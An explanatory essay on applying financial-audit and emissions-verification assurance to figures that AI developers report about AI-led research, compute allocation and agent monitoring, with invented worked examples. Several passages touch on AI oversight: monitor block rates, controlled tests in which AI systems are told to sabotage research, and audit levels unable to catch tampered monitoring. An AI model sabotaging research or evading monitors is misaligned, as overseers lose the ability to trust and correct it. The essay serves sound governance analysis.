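# Third-party assurance of the figures AI developers report, modelled on financial audits and emissions verification

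## What an assurance engagement is, and which figures AI developers report

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The share was under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic calculated the figures from its internal records, and outside readers cannot check them.

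Older industries use assurance, in which an independent professional (the practitioner) examines a figure that a company reports and states in writing whether it follows a stated set of rules. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's accounts, and many companies now also hire practitioners to verify their greenhouse-gas emissions. The companies that train the most advanced AI models, here called developers, have only recently begun to report figures about their own research: how they divide their computing power, what their AI agents do (agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), and how much AI speeds up the research. These figures matter because AI that helps to build better AI could push progress beyond what people can supervise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the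 evidence has to come from inside the companies.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose rules auditors in many countries follow, describes the general form of an assurance engagement in a standard called ISAE 3000. An engagement needs three parties. The responsible party, in this case Anthropic, answers for the thing reported on. The practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people who will rely on that conclusion, and they must include someone other than the responsible party, so a check that a company commissions purely for its own managers is internal audit or consultancy.

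The standard also distinguishes the subject matter from information about it. Here the subject matter is who did what in Anthropic's research during August 2026, and the 26% is information about it. Criteria, the written rules for calculating and judging a figure, connect the two, and many of the problems with AI figures start with the criteria.

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability looks like the hardest of these to meet here. Criteria are reliable if different competent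 people working from the same evidence reach roughly the same answer. For example, a researcher might ask Claude in one sentence to repair a faulty data pipeline, reject the first attempt with two lines of explanation, and accept the second. One rater might call that close direction and another might call it supervision. If raters disagree often enough, no amount of evidence will let a practitioner conclude that 26% is right, because the criteria don't determine the right answer.

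Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Auditors generally rank a confirmation directly from a company's bank above the company's own ledger, and a record that a well-controlled system makes automatically above someone's recollection. The practitioner then writes a report that identifies the figure and the criteria, describes the work, and gives a conclusion at one of two standard levels of confidence.

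### Assertions

A company that publishes a number makes several claims at once. Auditors call these claims assertions and test each one separately, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. For example, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute (the processing work that AI chips do) it used for AI research and development in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, went to safety work.

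Completeness is the claim that the figure includes everything that belongs in it. If Anthropic had left out a rented cluster used only for capability training, the true safety share would be below 6%. Accuracy is the claim that the chip-hours were recorded and added up correctly. Cut-off is the claim that the figure covers the right period. A training run that began on 10 July and ended on 16 July should contribute only the hours that fell inside the week, and the dates cover seven or eight days depending on whether 20 July counts. Classification is the claim that each job is in the right category. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and for that reason called its figures conservative, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Another developer could classify the same jobs as safety work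 and report a larger safety share without measuring anything incorrectly.

Auditors also test occurrence, the assertion that the recorded events took place. To do this, an auditor picks entries in the reported total and looks for the record behind each one. To test completeness, she must start from a source that the preparers of the figure did not control, such as a chip supplier's invoices, and look for each item in the total, because checking the entries already in the total would never reveal a cluster that was left out.

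Auditors usually worry that companies will overstate profits or omit emissions, and there are grounds for both kinds of worry about AI figures. Developers want to impress customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026. But companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has already found one understatement, though this isn't evidence of a motive. It compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

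Completeness also explains a smaller disagreement between the same two organisations. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration in progress at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released. Criteria stating which models count would have removed this source of disagreement.

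### Independence

Users gain little from a conclusion if the practitioner has reasons to please the responsible party. Professional codes therefore require both independence of mind, which means that the practitioner's judgement is free of pressure, and independence in appearance, which means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt this. The usual threats named in the codes are owning shares in the client, depending heavily on its fees, checking figures that one helped to prepare, and growing too close to its managers. The client still normally pays its auditor, but the rules limit their other dealings.

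METR is more financially independent of AI developers than an audit firm is of its clients. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and tokens (credits for running them), which it also uses for research and engineering. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report METR published in November 2026, after about eleven weeks with the company's data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make its work harder for others to check (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

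Financial auditors do not publish their working papers either, so hidden evidence alone does not distinguish METR's review from an audit. But readers of an audit opinion can also rely on public accounting rules and auditing standards, on regulators who in many countries can inspect the auditor's files, and on the client having no right to edit the opinion. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate some of its conclusions, namely its more detailed estimates, as well as the evidence behind them.

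### What assurance is not

People often use the word "audit" for several other kinds of outside scrutiny in AI. A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluation can also cover a whole company's practice, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report assesses the size of a risk, whereas an assurance engagement would conclude whether a number that one of those companies reported follows stated rules.

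Red-teamers attack a system to find its failures. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a list of successful attacks doesn't show how often the system fails. Red-teaming can produce a reportable figure if it is designed to. For example, Chan and colleagues propose instructing AI systems to sabotage research in a controlled setting and reporting the percentage of attempts that a company's oversight catches. A practitioner could attest to that percentage.

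Certification is a statement that a product or management system conforms to a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. A developer certified to that standard could still publish a wrong compute share.

Critical review is perhaps the practice closest to assurance. METR (2026) examined the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticized the sample size, question granularity and framing of the staff survey behind the argument. An assurance practitioner might well have raised the same objections, but would have needed criteria set in advance for how many staff a survey must reach and how it must ask its questions.

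### The figures that developers publish

Anthropic published its September figures in a post titled "Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs" and plans to report such figures regularly. They fall into three groups.

The headline figure for the AI-led share of research is 26%. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Estimates of speedup, meaning how many times faster research goes with AI than without it, belong in the same group, although they measure something different. A laboratory could hand much of its work to AI and gain little speed if one step that still depends on people holds up everything else.

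The main figure reported for the oversight of agents is the share of their decisions that monitoring software blocks. On Anthropic's systems in August, this was about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 blocks among more than a billion decisions. A rate this low is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and an undemanding monitor, so even a perfectly accurate count would leave the users' main question unanswered.

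Compute allocation gives the share for safety as 6%. Within AI-driven research, the safety share was about 12%. Ghaffary's news report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, soon combined the two into a range, stating that between 6 and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring. But the two shares have different denominators, and monitoring is only one branch of safety work. Partly to prevent such errors, an assurance report has to state the definition and the period next to the number.

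*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce its automation index, with validation by third parties. The figures from its main rival, OpenAI, are not currently comparable with the index. Eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. With an eight-hour day, that is almost 25 hours of agent running time per human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) rightly warns against reading this as three extra researchers, since an hour of running time may yield a great deal or nothing. OpenAI also reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and that its median researcher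 by agent usage consumed more than $600 of AI processing a day at list prices.

OpenAI's appendix contains the definitions and exclusions an auditor would read first. It defines a "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The agent-use metrics "cover most, but not all, usage", and OpenAI does not state how much is missing. The task success rates exclude every case whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and hopes the field will move towards shared standards. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale to grade how far AI leads the work, while OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of research activities to sort the tokens that agents consume, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable.

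Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had proposed a wider set of fourteen metrics in the spring of 2026. They rated each for feasibility (how easily a company could collect it) and sensitivity (how much it would reveal).

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| 2. Trials of humans, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
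| 3. Red-teaming of oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
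| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do unsupervised | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

They recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, and name metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13 as candidates. Staff surveys are easy to run and harmless to publish, but they are poor evidence. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated their productivity at around 12 times its unaided level, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Companies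 probably keep meticulous records of how they distribute compute, to control costs, but that distribution is among the figures they would least like to show. Assurance suits such figures because the practitioner can see the confidential records while users see only the figure and the conclusion.

How well it would suit each of the three groups depends on four things, on which the published accounts allow only first answers.

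| Group | Are there criteria? | Are there records? | Can an outsider corroborate? | How much is judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of research, and speedup | In part: a published scale for the share, no agreed method for speedup | Internal messages and documents that staff wrote for other purposes; benchmark scores; surveys | Hardly, without access to the company | Most of it |
| Oversight of agents | Each company defines its own agents, decisions and interventions | Yes, system logs in very large numbers | Hardly, since the logs stay inside the company | Little in the counting, much in deciding what deserved a block |
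| Compute allocation | Units are standard, categories are not | Yes, cluster and cost records | In part: outsiders can estimate totals from spending, not the fine split | Concentrated in sorting jobs into categories |

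## Limited and reasonable assurance, shown on a greenhouse-gas inventory

Practitioners offer assurance at two levels. Reasonable assurance gives high confidence, as in the audit of a company's accounts. Limited assurance gives less confidence and takes less work. Greenhouse-gas inventories illustrate the difference well because companies buy both levels for them. They are also calculated much like compute figures, by recording a physical quantity and multiplying it by a conversion factor.

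### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that a practitioner gives a clean conclusion on a figure that is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to change a user's decision. Auditors break it into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error gets into the figure. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss it.

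audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the practitioner can only assess them. She can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

For example, suppose that staff type hundreds of meter readings into a spreadsheet by hand, and the practitioner puts inherent risk at 80%. A manager checks the spreadsheet, but not carefully, so the practitioner puts control risk at 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance that the figure contains a material error before she starts. If she accepts an audit risk of 5%, her detection risk can be at most 12.5% (5 divided by 40), so her procedures have to catch seven out of eight material errors. If she accepts 20%, they only have to catch half.

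Auditors who put a number on the acceptable risk often use 5% for reasonable assurance. The standards don't set a number, and the 20% for limited assurance is an illustration. Under the standards, the practitioner accepts more risk in a limited engagement, but the result must still be meaningful to users. Otherwise, if the company had good automatic meters and the chance of a material error were only 10%, a practitioner who accepts a 20% risk could follow the formula and sign without doing any work.

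The formula also understates how often clean conclusions are wrong. Of 1,000 inventories like the one above, about 400 contain a material error. At 12.5% detection risk, the practitioner misses 50 of those and gives them clean conclusions along with the 600 sound inventories, so about 7.7% of her clean conclusions are wrong. At 50% detection risk, she misses 200, and a quarter of her clean conclusions are wrong. Both shares assume that she never rejects a sound inventory, and they would be higher if she did.

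### Which standards apply

ISAE 3000 is the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements, and ISAE 3410 applies it to greenhouse-gas statements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote both. ISAE 3000 remains in force, but the IAASB has approved the withdrawal of ISAE 3410 for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to Acts Online's *IAASB Withdraws ISAE 3410 for ISSA 5000* (2025). Its replacement, ISSA 5000, covers every kind of sustainability information and takes effect on the same date, according to *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), a set of answers from IAASB staff.

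So a company whose financial year is the calendar year will generally have its 2026 inventory verified under ISAE 3410, even though the work happens in 2027, and its 2027 inventory under ISSA 5000. Countries can adopt ISSA 5000 at different times. In Australia, the version adopted by the standard-setter, the AUASB (2025), applies to the country's largest companies from financial years beginning on 1 January 2025.

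ISO 14064-3, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization whose current version dates from 2019, also distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance. It matters in practice because accountants do only a minority of this assurance work. In 2020, accounting firms checked fewer than 20% of the assured sustainability reports of large American companies, and engineering and consulting firms checked most of the rest, according to *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention* (Gelfand, 2024).

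A compute figure isn't sustainability information in the ordinary sense, so an accountant attesting to one would normally work under ISAE 3000.

ISSA 5000 is the clearest of the four on how the work differs, because it marks paragraphs that apply only to limited engagements with an L and those that apply only to reasonable ones with an R. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide Sustainability Assurance* (2025) explains that the practitioner responds to risk for each disclosure in a limited engagement, and for each assertion within a disclosure in a reasonable one. For a company's gas consumption, the practitioner in a limited engagement considers where the gas figure as a whole is likely to be wrong. In a reasonable engagement, she considers separately whether the figure is complete, accurate, in the right period and in the right category.

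In a reasonable engagement, the practitioner must also consider detailed testing of every material disclosure, even one she thinks is low-risk. The IAASB dropped this requirement for limited engagements while finalising the standard, according to a paper from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB. In a limited engagement, the practitioner can therefore accept a large figure that seems low-risk after little more than a conversation about it.

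### Verifying an inventory step by step

Corbel Tiles is an invented company with two plants. It reports emissions of 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, a unit that converts each greenhouse gas to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) for 2026. Each line of its inventory multiplies activity data (a measure of what the company did) by an emission factor (the gas released per unit of activity).

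| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas for kilns | 50,000,000 kWh | 0.18 kg per kWh | 9,000 t |
| Diesel for trucks | 400,000 litres | 2.5 kg per litre | 1,000 t |
| Purchased electricity | 20,000,000 kWh | 0.20 kg per kWh | 4,000 t |

The gas and diesel are Scope 1, the company's own emissions. The electricity is Scope 2, which covers the energy a company buys. Suppose the practitioner treats errors adding up to 5% of the total, or 700 tonnes, as material.

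At either level of assurance, the practitioner begins by learning how Corbel produces its figures. In a limited engagement she does this mostly by asking who collects the gas bills, who enters them and what software adds them up. In a reasonable engagement she must also examine the design of the relevant controls and see for herself that staff use them. If Corbel says that a second person reviews the spreadsheet every month, she asks to see the reviewer's notes.

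**Source documents.** A limited engagement relies on ratios. Corbel's figures show 5.7% less gas per tonne of tiles than the year before, which the energy manager attributes to new burners. Under ISAE 3410, the practitioner in a limited engagement must ask about an unexpected change and consider whether the answer calls for more work. Here the practitioner finds the answer sensible and does no more work on it.

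In a reasonable-assurance engagement she needs evidence for the answer. She asks for the installation records and learns that the burners arrived in December, too late to have saved much. She then gets a list of the year's 24 bills directly from the gas supplier and compares it with the spreadsheet. Corbel never entered the larger plant's March bill, which was for 3,000,000 kWh, or 540 tonnes of CO2e.

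**Meter calibration.** Corbel measures its diesel with a meter on the depot pump, and meters drift. A practitioner giving limited assurance asks when the meter was last calibrated and perhaps looks at the certificate, which is in date. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance also compares the pump's total with the year's fuel deliveries, adjusting for the fuel in the tank at the start and end of the year. Deliveries come to about 421,000 litres, 21,000 more than the pump's total. A technician then pumps exactly 100 litres into a test can, and the meter shows 95. The unrecorded fuel accounts for 53 tonnes of emissions.

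**Site visits.** Under ISAE 3410, the practitioner decides at either level whether she needs to visit significant facilities. In a limited engagement she might spend a day at the larger plant. In a reasonable engagement she would probably visit both and look for things that burn fuel but don't appear in the inventory. The smaller plant's forklifts run on propane, which Corbel's purchasing department records as workshop supplies, so nobody working on the inventory knew about it. The propane adds 150 tonnes of emissions.

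**Factors and recalculation.** Both practitioners compare the emission factors with the published tables, since it takes only a few minutes. Corbel used last year's electricity factor instead of the current 0.21 kg per kWh, so its figure is 200 tonnes too low. Both also redo the multiplication. The reasonable-assurance practitioner also rebuilds the activity data from the bills and checks that the gas factor matches the way the supplier measures energy. Suppliers can state the energy in gas with or without the heat that escapes in water vapour, and using the wrong factor shifts the result by about 10%, which for Corbel would be 900 tonnes.

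**Evaluating the errors.** The practitioner lists what she has found, adds it up and asks the company to correct it.

| Error | Size | Limited engagement | Reasonable engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing gas bill | 540 t | Missed | Found |
| Drifting diesel meter | 53 t | Missed | Found |
| Forklift propane | 150 t | Missed | Found |
| Old electricity factor | 200 t | Found | Found |
| Total found | | 200 t | 943 t |

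Each error is below 700 tonnes, but together they reach that amount, which is why practitioners keep a running list of errors. After the reasonable engagement, Corbel corrects everything and publishes 14,943 tonnes. After the limited engagement, it corrects only the electricity error and publishes 14,200 tonnes, which is too low by 743 tonnes, or slightly more than 5% of the published figure. The practitioner in the limited engagement has arguably followed the standard throughout, yet has given a clean conclusion on a materially wrong number.

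I chose the errors to produce this result. A more suspicious practitioner doing the limited assurance would have asked when the burners were installed. ISAE 3410 would have required her to keep investigating until she could settle the matter, but only once she had reason to think the figure might be materially wrong.

The practitioner giving reasonable assurance concludes with wording such as "In our opinion, Corbel's greenhouse-gas statement complies, in all material respects, with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol" (the most widely used rules for company inventories). The practitioner giving limited assurance concludes that, based on the work described, nothing has come to her attention that causes her to believe that the statement does not comply. American practitioners call the reasonable assurance engagement an examination and the limited one a review.

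A limited report also has to summarise the work done, because the amount varies so much between engagements. Two limited reports can have identically worded conclusions after very different amounts of checking, and readers have to consult the summary to find out how much was done. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) show only where this summary goes and what it generally covers, and practitioners write the text themselves.

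### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

If Corbel had refused to make the corrections, the practitioner could not have given a clean conclusion. A practitioner's choice among the alternatives depends on whether the problem is a known error or missing evidence, and on how much of the statement it affects.

Suppose Corbel corrects everything except the gas bill and the propane, leaving an error of 690 tonnes. The practitioner considers even this error material because the company is close to a promised target, so she gives a qualified conclusion that the statement complies except for the omitted gas and propane. Readers can still use the rest of the statement. If Corbel had instead left out its entire larger plant, the total would be too inaccurate for an exception to be enough, and she would give an adverse conclusion that the statement does not comply.

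She might also lack the evidence to know. If a flood had destroyed one month of diesel records, she would qualify her conclusion. If it had destroyed nearly all of Corbel's records, or the company had refused to show them, she would disclaim, meaning she would give no conclusion. Either kind of gap can also arise in a limited engagement, where a qualified conclusion reads "except for this matter, nothing has come to our attention". ISO 14064-3 has the same outcomes but calls a qualified opinion "modified".

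The rules on missing evidence may be more relevant to AI developers. A developer that gave a practitioner access to its own clusters but not its rented ones could expect a qualified conclusion at best.

### Whether readers notice the level

The two levels are useful only if users treat them differently. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors. Each participant read an invented electronics company's statement about its water use and an assurance report at one of the two levels, then rated their confidence in the statement on 11-point scales.

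The students had less confidence in the statement when it came with limited rather than reasonable assurance (p = 0.003), but they still had more confidence in the limited version than the auditors did (p = 0.040). With reasonable assurance, the two groups' confidence did not differ detectably (p = 0.665).

I think this is decent evidence for a modest gap. The key test, whether the gap is larger at the limited level, only just reaches significance (p = 0.042, one-tailed). On the other hand, the researchers quizzed participants on the level of assurance and corrected anyone who got it wrong. Real investors get no such help, so they may well do worse than the students. The comparison also treats auditors' confidence as the right answer, but the researchers didn't check it against how often assured figures turn out to be wrong.

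The auditors' answers fit the audit risk model in one respect. They thought that managers who reported to a wide range of groups were more credible than those who reported only to investors, but this didn't affect their confidence in the assured statement. Under the model, an auditor who thinks a client is less credible should do more work until the remaining risk is the same.

The gap matters because readers usually get limited assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that 66% of sustainability reports from S&P 500 companies had some assurance, while fewer than 10% of reports from the thousand largest listed American companies had reasonable assurance.

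### Whether assurance improves the data

*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) compares companies with and without assurance in a dataset of 30,926 listed firms from 2016 to 2021. Excluding emissions estimated by a data provider left 19,950 yearly observations. Companies with assurance reported Scope 1 emissions 13.7% higher than similar companies without it, and emissions relative to size 9.5% higher. The researchers suggest that companies without assurance choose favourable factors or leave out some emissions, as Corbel did.

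Selection could also explain this. Companies that pollute more face more pressure from investors and the press, and may hire a practitioner for that reason. The study adjusts for industry, country, revenue and number of employees, which probably removes only some of the problem. It records only whether a company had assurance, so it can't show whether reasonable assurance does more than limited.

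In *Carbon Accounting Quality*, Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2024) predicted each company's emissions from its industry and production, and counted a large gap between the predicted and reported figures as a sign of poor accounting. According to Gelfand, assurance improved quality by 26% for Scope 1 and 34% for Scope 2. This measure is rough, since a company with unusually clean kilns would score poorly even if it reported its emissions accurately.

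Two of their other findings make me more inclined to believe that the checking itself helps. The improvement appeared only in the scope that the practitioner had checked, and it was larger when the work was more thorough. A company that was simply more conscientious would probably have improved in both scopes. Companies in three EU countries that had not chosen assurance also improved after it became mandatory there.

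Practitioners sometimes find errors that change published numbers. The fragrance company Givaudan corrected its 2014 energy and carbon dioxide figures in 2015 and credited the accounting firm EY with finding the mistakes during its assurance work, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

The audit risk model doesn't cover the possibility that a practitioner finds an error and doesn't report it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) documents false reporting in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Independent technicians took the same readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. In ordinary audits, 29% of readings falsely showed the factory as meeting the legal limit. Many audits cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that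 some auditors never took them.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, checked 20% of their readings without warning and, in the second year, paid them according to accuracy. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't say how much each contributed. Pollution readings in Gujarat also differ greatly from a carbon inventory signed by a large accounting firm, which has a reputation to lose. Still, a practitioner who doesn't take the readings has a detection risk of 100%, whatever level of assurance they claim to give.

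### The same procedure on a compute figure

Suppose a developer reports using 20 million chip-hours in a quarter, equivalent to about 9,000 chips running day and night. To convert this into operations (FLOP), it multiplies by 3,600 seconds, by the chip's top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and by 30%, the share of that speed its jobs reach, which gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each step in the verification of Corbel's gas has a counterpart in checking this figure.

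| Step | Corbel's gas | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Activity data | kWh burned | Chip-hours in the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips |
| Source documents | Supplier's bills | Cloud invoices, chip purchases, electricity bills |
| Calibration | Compare the meter with a known quantity | Run a job with a known number of operations and compare it with the logs |
| Site visit | Look for unlisted equipment | Count the machines and compare them with the list of clusters |
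| Conversion factor | Published table | Top speed from the chip maker, share reached from the developer |
| Recalculation | Rebuild the total from bills | Rebuild the total from job records |

A limited engagement might compare chip-hours with electricity use and with the previous quarter's total, ask about anything unusual, and redo the arithmetic. A reasonable engagement would also test the controls over the scheduler's records, trace individual jobs, and ask the cloud companies to confirm directly how many hours they billed.

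The conversion factor is the weakest part. Burning a given amount of gas releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, and governments publish the number, but nobody publishes the share of top speed that a particular developer's jobs reach. That share varies from job to job. If the true average were 40% instead of 30%, the total would be a third higher, so the practitioner would have to verify the factor as well as the chip-hours.

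A developer can avoid this problem by reporting only chip-hours, or by reporting a share. In a share such as Anthropic's 6% for safety research, the factor cancels out only if every job runs on similar chips at similar efficiency. Suppose 1.2 million of the 20 million chip-hours (6%) went to safety, but safety researchers used older chips that ran half as fast as the others. Measured in operations, their share would be about 3%. Both numbers are correct, so the criteria have to specify which one the developer is reporting.

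The gas example has no counterpart to the problem of sorting jobs into safety and capability work, and tracing chip-hours doesn't solve it.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed an alternative to accountants' two levels: four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI developers' safety and security claims and practices. They drew partly on the accounting levels, and AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance". The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

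| Level | Length | Access | What auditors would still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
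| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, detailed compute accounting, any process or decision | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already possible and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being, but that both might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

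The accounting levels describe how confident a practitioner is in one statement. She can give reasonable assurance on Corbel's diesel without giving any on its gas. An AAL also describes how much of the company the auditors have examined, from a single AI system at AAL-1 to everything the company does at AAL-3. A developer could therefore have reasonable assurance on its compute share even if its safety practices had not reached any AAL.

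The schemes also treat fraud differently. In a financial audit, reasonable assurance covers material errors from fraud as well as from mistakes, although auditors accept that they can miss skilful forgery or collusion. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to find mistakes but probably not fraud. Practitioners giving reasonable assurance are therefore held to a higher standard on fraud than AAL-2 auditors, even though an AAL-2 audit has a much broader scope.

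Higher AALs also require more independence. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors, a requirement the Gujarat experiment gives some support. Accountants' independence rules, by contrast, are broadly the same for limited and reasonable engagements, and the client usually pays for both.

Among reported figures, the mismatch matters most for compute. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically hard and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take companies' claims about it on trust. Auditors can't rule out large undisclosed training runs until AAL-3. But a practitioner who gives reasonable assurance on a company's total compute has to test whether the total is complete, so for that one figure she needs evidence available only at higher AALs. She could make the job easier by attesting only to the chip-hours used in a list of named clusters,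 but users would then have to decide whether the list was the right one.

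## Whose compute and whose agents belong in the figure

Someone has to decide which clusters a compute figure covers. Greenhouse-gas accounting has had written rules for a similar decision about emissions since 2001, when two nonprofits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, published the first edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard. The 2004 edition is still the latest, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026).

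### Three ways to draw the boundary

An organizational boundary determines which businesses and facilities count in a company's figure. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* defines three rules for setting this boundary, and a company following the Protocol must choose one and apply it throughout.

Under **equity share**, a company counts each operation in proportion to its economic interest, which is usually the percentage it owns. Percentages multiply down a chain of ownership. *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency's former Climate Leaders programme, gives the example of an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries. Holland owns 83% of a subsidiary that owns 50% of a joint venture, so it counts 41.5% of the venture's emissions.

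Under **financial control**, a company counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its economic benefit. In practice these are the operations its accounts treat as subsidiaries. It counts no emissions from other operations, except that partners who share financial control of an operation each count their percentage share of its emissions.

Under **operational control**, a company counts everything from operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies, usually the facilities it runs.

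Ownership and control don't always go together. Holland owns only 43% of a company called QuickFix, but its accounts treat QuickFix as a subsidiary, so it counts 100% of QuickFix's emissions under financial control. It owns 56% of another company, Nallo, but doesn't control it, so it counts none of Nallo's emissions under either control rule.

The company then sorts its emissions into scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources inside the boundary, and Scope 2 covers those from purchased energy. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, such as those from making the goods it buys and using the products it sells, and includes investments and leased assets outside the boundary. In a worked example in Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach*, a company without financial control of a joint venture reports 0% of the venture's emissions in Scopes 1 and 2, but considers its share in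 Scope 3. Developers' compute figures have no equivalent of Scope 3, so they leave out anything outside the boundary.

### One developer, three totals

Tern AI is an invented developer. In one quarter it uses 20 units of compute in its own cluster, 60 units that it rents from a cloud company, and all 100 units that a joint venture produces. Tern owns 40% of the venture, and a partner operates it.

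| Rule | Own cluster | Joint venture | Rented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Operational control | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Use (not a Protocol rule) | 20 | 100 | 60 | 180 |

Financial control gives 60 if Tern and its partner share control of the venture, and 20 if the partner has it alone.

Each total is defensible. The 60 reflects what Tern's shareholders have paid for and would lose if the chips became worthless. The 20 covers the machines that Tern can count, inspect and switch off without asking anyone. The 180 is the compute used in Tern's research, and is the only one of the three that a government could use to judge how much research Tern can do.

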